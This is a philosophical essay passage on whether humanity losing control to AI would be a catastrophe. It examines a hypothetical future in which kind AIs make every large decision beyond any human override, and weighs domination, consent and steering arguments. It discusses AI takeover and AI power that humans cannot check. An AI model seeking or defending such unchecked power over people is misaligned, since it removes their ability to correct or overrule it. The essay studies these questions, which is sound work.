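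Control in this sense is also different from welfare. If AI provided everyone with excellent meals whatever they did, eating well would be a foregone conclusion, so by Chin and colleagues' definition nobody would be in control of it. An argument that people will lose control therefore does not show that their lives will go badly. Having control can also leave people worse off, as when a heavy smoker always manages to buy cigarettes.

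The broad definition weakens the objection more than it weakens the rewriting. Lee's claim that "we never had control" is false if control includes growing food, curing infections and getting to work on time, because people have long achieved many such goals reliably. The claim is plausible only for a few very ambitious goals, such as choosing the direction of technology or civilisation. A critic must therefore limit the objection to those goals, and it then doesn't count against arguments about other goals.

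Chin and colleagues go further and claim that humanity itself has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. If this were true of civilisation's long-run course, the objection would fail completely. But they also say that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. They accept that we can infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as when we say that mathematics as a field aims to discover mathematical truths.

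Inferring goals from what a group ends up doing works badly for humanity as a whole. The spread of farming would count as a goal that humanity achieved, even though nobody chose it, and humanity could hardly ever fail to be in control. To show that people steered the outcome, we need a goal that somebody held before it happened and that helped to bring it about.

Their best examples are the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, because governments stated those aims in advance. But setting a goal meets only half of the definition, and global emissions kept rising after governments agreed the protocol. Even complete success would have shown only that governments can meet a target over a decade or two, not that they can choose civilisation's long-run course.

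## Cases that count as catastrophes only if power or steering matters

Imagine that by 2100 AI systems make every large decision. They write the laws, set the budgets, settle disputes between countries and decide who may build on other planets. People can petition them, and the AIs often listen, but no vote, court, strike or army can overrule them. Life is otherwise very good. Nobody died when the AIs took charge. People live to 120 in good health, own several times as much as they do today, and choose their own work, friends and religion. We also assume that the AIs are kind and always will be, because otherwise they might starve or kill people, and the survival version of the argument already covers that risk.

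There is no loss here under the survival version, because nobody dies early, or under the welfare version, as long as people's lives would have gone no better without AI. Someone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences might count the frustration of people who want to govern themselves, so suppose also that few people mind. Even Garfinkel's worry about control over one's own life doesn't apply. A reader commenting on an essay from the research group Forethought made a similar distinction, observing that most people today have little political power but still have agency in their own lives, and that they might have more of it under a benevolent emperor.

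Anyone who still considers the 2100 case a catastrophe needs a further premise. That premise might be that nobody should live under a power they cannot check, that humanity has missed its chance to choose its future, or that choosing the future is valuable whatever people choose.

### Domination by a kind master

A slave might have a master who never beats her, never gives her an order and lets her come and go as she likes. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) follows a Roman tradition in which she is still not free. This view, called republicanism, defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not the other ever uses it. She would count as free if freedom only required that nobody actually stopped her from doing what she wants.

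Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes a more exact definition from Pettit's earlier work. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent who holds it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax need not be arbitrary, because citizens of a democracy can argue against it and vote out the government that introduced it. Pettit calls this ability to push back "antipower". *Digital Domination* (2025) explains it as reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern one's life, which the people of 2100 lack.

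Sparrow begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Some people like the idea, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has said that we want to be the family pet. Many researchers have tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI care about people, but Sparrow thinks that success would not be enough, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and any freedom they have lasts only as long as their owners allow it.

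Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries out their wishes, as a civil service does for a parliament. He replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who reject its reasons can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He then considers an AI that is guaranteed never to *want* to harm people. He admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits, but holds that people would still be unfree, since the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system. If someone did, its fixed idea of people's interests might diverge from their own.

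By this standard, the people of 2100 live under domination if the AIs could be unkind, even though they never will be. The difference between AIs that never will be unkind and AIs that cannot be is a subtle basis for calling this a catastrophe. It matters more in practice, where nobody could be sure of the AIs' kindness and people would have reason to flatter them. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence much as cats and dogs try to please their owners. He contrasts this with Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

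### Why an unsteered history does not excuse a master

A history that nobody steered differs from one in which a single master had power over everyone. Competition pushed foragers into farming, but competition is not an agent that can decide to interfere in someone's life. The table compares steering with domination.

| | Can they steer civilisation? | Does anyone have unchecked power over them? |
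|---|---|---|
| Foragers before farming | No | Nobody has it over all of them |
| A slave with a kind master | No | Yes, her master |
| Citizens of a well-run democracy | No | Far less than over the slave |
| People in the 2100 case | No | Yes, the AIs, and over everyone |

The answers about steering are all the same, but the answers about domination differ, so the complaint about domination passes the zero-steering test.

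A critic could say that domination is nothing new, since slaves, serfs and the subjects of kings all had masters. The critic is right that the loss depends on how people would otherwise have lived. Someone who would have lived under a cruel dictator loses much less if kind AIs take control than a Norwegian voter does. But the masters of the past were mortal and needed soldiers who might desert, and their subjects sometimes escaped or rebelled.

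People have also been able to reform the institutions that dominated them, by replacing officials or restricting their powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that there is nothing to reform in this way if the domination comes from a gap in ability rather than from an institution's design. People would have to remain able in practice to override an agent more capable than they are. Bales mentions that AIs which care about people might set up institutions to limit the power of those that don't. This would make people safer, but whether it would make them free in Pettit's sense depends on whether they could use the institutions themselves. If only other AIs could enforce the limits, people would still have no antipower.

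### Whether domination can be justified

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. If people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want God to exist either. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, will reject that conclusion, so they must also reject one of Sparrow's premises.

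Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a humanity made decadent and fearful by new technologies, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can never act against human interests would allow the attacks, while one that can would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although people are less free in it. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because without it children would lose the care and intimacy they need. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

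The alien example is a good reason to let something stop humanity from committing atrocities, but a much weaker reason to let AIs make every large decision, including those that affect only the people who would otherwise make them. Parents' power is also limited in ways that the AIs' power is not, since other adults can intervene and children grow up. And even if a good reason outweighs a loss of freedom, people have still lost that freedom.

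Consent might remove the loss altogether, as it does for the players under Bales's basketball coach, who agree to the coach's power and benefit from it. The people of 2100 benefit by assumption. If nine in ten of them had voted for the AIs to take over, one could reasonably argue that the AIs' power was legitimate, at least over those who voted for it. But unlike the players, who can leave the team, the people of 2100 cannot withdraw their consent, and their grandchildren will never have given any. If they could take the power back, they could overrule the AIs, and Sparrow's complaint would largely disappear. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, although he would regard this prospect as a threat.

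There is also some doubt about whether an AI can be a master. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who has challenged Pettit's emphasis on freedom, defends a related ideal, which Pettit quotes as "having no other individual as master". If AI systems are not individuals in the relevant sense, their power might be more like the weather's, which can ruin people's plans without making them inferior to anyone.

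Even if the AIs dominate people, the domination would have to be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. On Pettit's view, any domination reduces freedom, so an employee with a capricious boss also loses some freedom, but that is hardly a catastrophe. Sparrow's supporters can reply that the AIs' power covers everyone, extends to nearly every choice and never ends. But they still have to weigh that power against what people gain. A woman dying of cancer at fifty might gladly accept a master who never interferes in exchange for seventy more years, and it isn't obvious that she would be making a mistake.

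### A chance that humanity has never used

On the night before a country's first election, generals seize power and cancel the vote. A woman who had planned to vote has lost the chance to choose a government, even though she has never chosen one.

One of Garfinkel's proposals for rewording the fear of losing control has the same structure. He suggests that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in, and might miss it by handling AI badly. One of his commenters pointed out that people could lose the potential to control the future without ever having had control. The argument therefore assumes that people could steer the future, but the history of farming cannot refute it.

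This argument fails the zero-steering test because it depends on what humans could do in the future, and the test assumes that they would steer nothing even if AI went well. Failing the test does not make it wrong. To refute it, a critic has to show that humanity could never steer, which is a much stronger claim than that it never has.

Garfinkel notes that people could miss the chance even if no AI is misaligned. He compares this with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics rather than the design of the technology. Similarly, countries might have perfectly obedient AI systems and still fail to agree on what to do with them.

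Another commenter made the stronger claim that humanity has never had meaningful control of its future, but that AI will now take control one way or another, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last opportunity. The commenter accepted that this is less likely to be true than Garfinkel's version, but thought it important enough that people working on AI risk could reasonably bet most of their effort on it.

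The claim that such an outcome would last is the harder part to defend. If many AIs compete, they may be no better at choosing the future than people have been, and people or their descendants might get another chance to choose it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives two reasons why a future shaped by competition might be permanent. First, people's preferences might change until they liked how things had turned out. Second, the greatest social changes in history have followed changes in how people produce things, such as the rise of farming and industry, and changes of that kind might stop once every process is about as efficient as it can be.

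### What could end competition

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that humanity can avoid such a future only through a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any one of these might be enough, though that isn't guaranteed.

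A **world government** could ban practices that people don't want but that help whoever adopts them. No government has ever ruled the whole world, though states have grown much larger over the centuries. Countries might gradually hand power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15%, roughly where he puts the United States and China, to 95%. Nuclear weapons might still protect the other countries. A world government would also have to last, since even a million years is a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

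**Strong coordination** works without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them, and each boat moved along one spot every day. They didn't need police to enforce this, because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had every reason to object. Countries did something similar when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Better technology might help, such as reliable lie detectors for leaders or robots that rival states build together to enforce a treaty.

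Trust would remain a problem. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads but secretly cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Some people expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, but Assadi points out that if these AIs resemble today's machine learning systems, their code may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

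People with a strong defensive advantage can ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept foraging long after farmers had taken over the continents, because for most of that time nobody could reach them in large numbers. Distance might protect people again in space, where the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. It is unclear whether future weapons will favour defence on shorter timescales.

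Because an evolutionary future follows if all three are missing, multiplying the probabilities gives a minimum for how likely it is:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works. They apply to futures in which humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI.

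| | Optimist | Middle | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| No strong coordination, given the above | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| No strong defensive advantage, given both | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Evolutionary future, at least | 8% | 21% | 68% |
| Humanity chooses its future, at most | 92% | 79% | 32% |

The figures Assadi gave on Hear This Idea imply a minimum of about one in ten. He need not think humanity has a 90% chance of choosing its future, because a world government might be incompetent, or competition might start again among its officials. Choosing the future also requires knowing the very long-run effects of actions today, and he leaves open whether anyone could ever know them.

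Suppose someone in the middle column thinks that, when one of the three conditions holds, there is a 50% chance that people will know enough and govern well enough to steer. Humanity's chance of choosing its future is then 79% × 50%, or about 40%, if AI does not take over. A 20% risk of takeover lowers it to about 32%. The takeover risk reduces the chance by eight percentage points, while competition, ignorance and bad government reduce it by sixty. On these numbers, a takeover would destroy a real chance of choosing the future, but preventing one would be a fairly small part of securing that choice.

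### Who would choose, and whether they would choose well

Advanced AI could also make a choice last. Assadi observes that AI systems need not age or die, that they could store complicated values without errors, and that people could reset them if their goals drifted. In his terms, humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" had decided the systems' goals, so a dozen people in one company could be enough.

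This conflicts with the complaint about domination. Someone who wants humanity to take its chance may have to support a world government or a small group with lasting control, and everyone else would live under a power they could not check. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with or keep up with. Assadi is more hopeful about coordination between states, which would also reduce the risk of war.

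Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the people who had it would have chosen a better future than the default one. If the kings of Europe had been given a chance to lock in their values in 1500 and missed it, we would probably be glad.

How good the default is depends on what replaces human choice. Assadi reports that opinions are sharply divided on competition, with Hanson expecting a very good result and the blogger Scott Alexander a very bad one. Assadi himself guesses that the result would be better than nothing but worth improving if that doesn't require extreme risks. He also thinks people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences have more reason for optimism, because evolution tends to produce creatures whose environment satisfies many of their preferences.

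In the 2100 case, the default is that the AIs rule. The lost chance is bad only if humans would have chosen better than AIs that are reliably kind and far more intelligent. They might have, for instance by using the rest of the galaxy for something the AIs don't care about, but that is a claim about outcomes and needs evidence about what each side would do. If the AIs would have chosen just as well, Garfinkel's condition isn't met, and the remaining objection must be that humans didn't choose.

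### Steering for its own sake

Two futures could be identical except that humans chose the first and AIs chose the second. Someone who thinks the first is better believes that steering has value in itself. If average welfare starts at 8 out of 10 in both futures, we can find out how much she values steering by asking whether she would still prefer the first with welfare at 7, or at 4. If she would accept no reduction at all, she can hardly call the loss of steering a catastrophe.

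The philosopher Sean Donahue gives one reason to value collective choice apart from its results. He grants that some of the usual objections to *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know most, may not apply when the rulers are AIs. His remaining objection, as Stone summarises it, is that AI rule would deny peoples "the opportunity for collective moral achievement". If a country abolishes slavery because campaigners persuaded their neighbours, its people have achieved something that they would not have achieved if an AI had abolished it for them, even though the slaves would be just as free.

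This reason also applies to choices much smaller than steering civilisation. Countries abolished slavery at least partly through deliberate political effort, though nobody was choosing civilisation's long-run course. The people of 2100 can no longer do such things together, and even if humans were never in control of the future, it doesn't follow that they never had this ability. Donahue's view is therefore easier to defend by appealing to collective achievement than to control of the future.

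Someone who insists on steering itself has more to prove, because they have to show that humans already steer the future or could do so. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, claims in *What failure looks like* that we already do. He writes that people thinking and talking about the future they want are currently "a powerful force that is able to steer our trajectory", but will become weaker as AI reasoning improves. If he is right, the objection's historical premise is false, at least for the present.

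But a powerful force does not necessarily decide the outcome. Garfinkel guesses that, without technological and economic change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did. This is a guess about a period when people could not coordinate across the world, but it suggests that deliberation would have to play a much larger part than it did then to count as steering.

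The alternative is to rely on steering that humans could get, and then Assadi's conditions apply again. On the middle figures above, a takeover would deprive humanity of a 40% chance of steering. Someone who values steering for its own sake should put the loss at about 40% of the value of steering, and a sceptic should put it much lower.

They also have to explain why *humans* should do the steering. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He would be as happy to give them some control of the future as to give it to human children who don't share his exact values. This is a good argument against reserving all power for humans, but it does not justify the 2100 case, where the AIs have all the power, just as a parent's willingness to share decisions with her children would not justify their taking away her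 vote.
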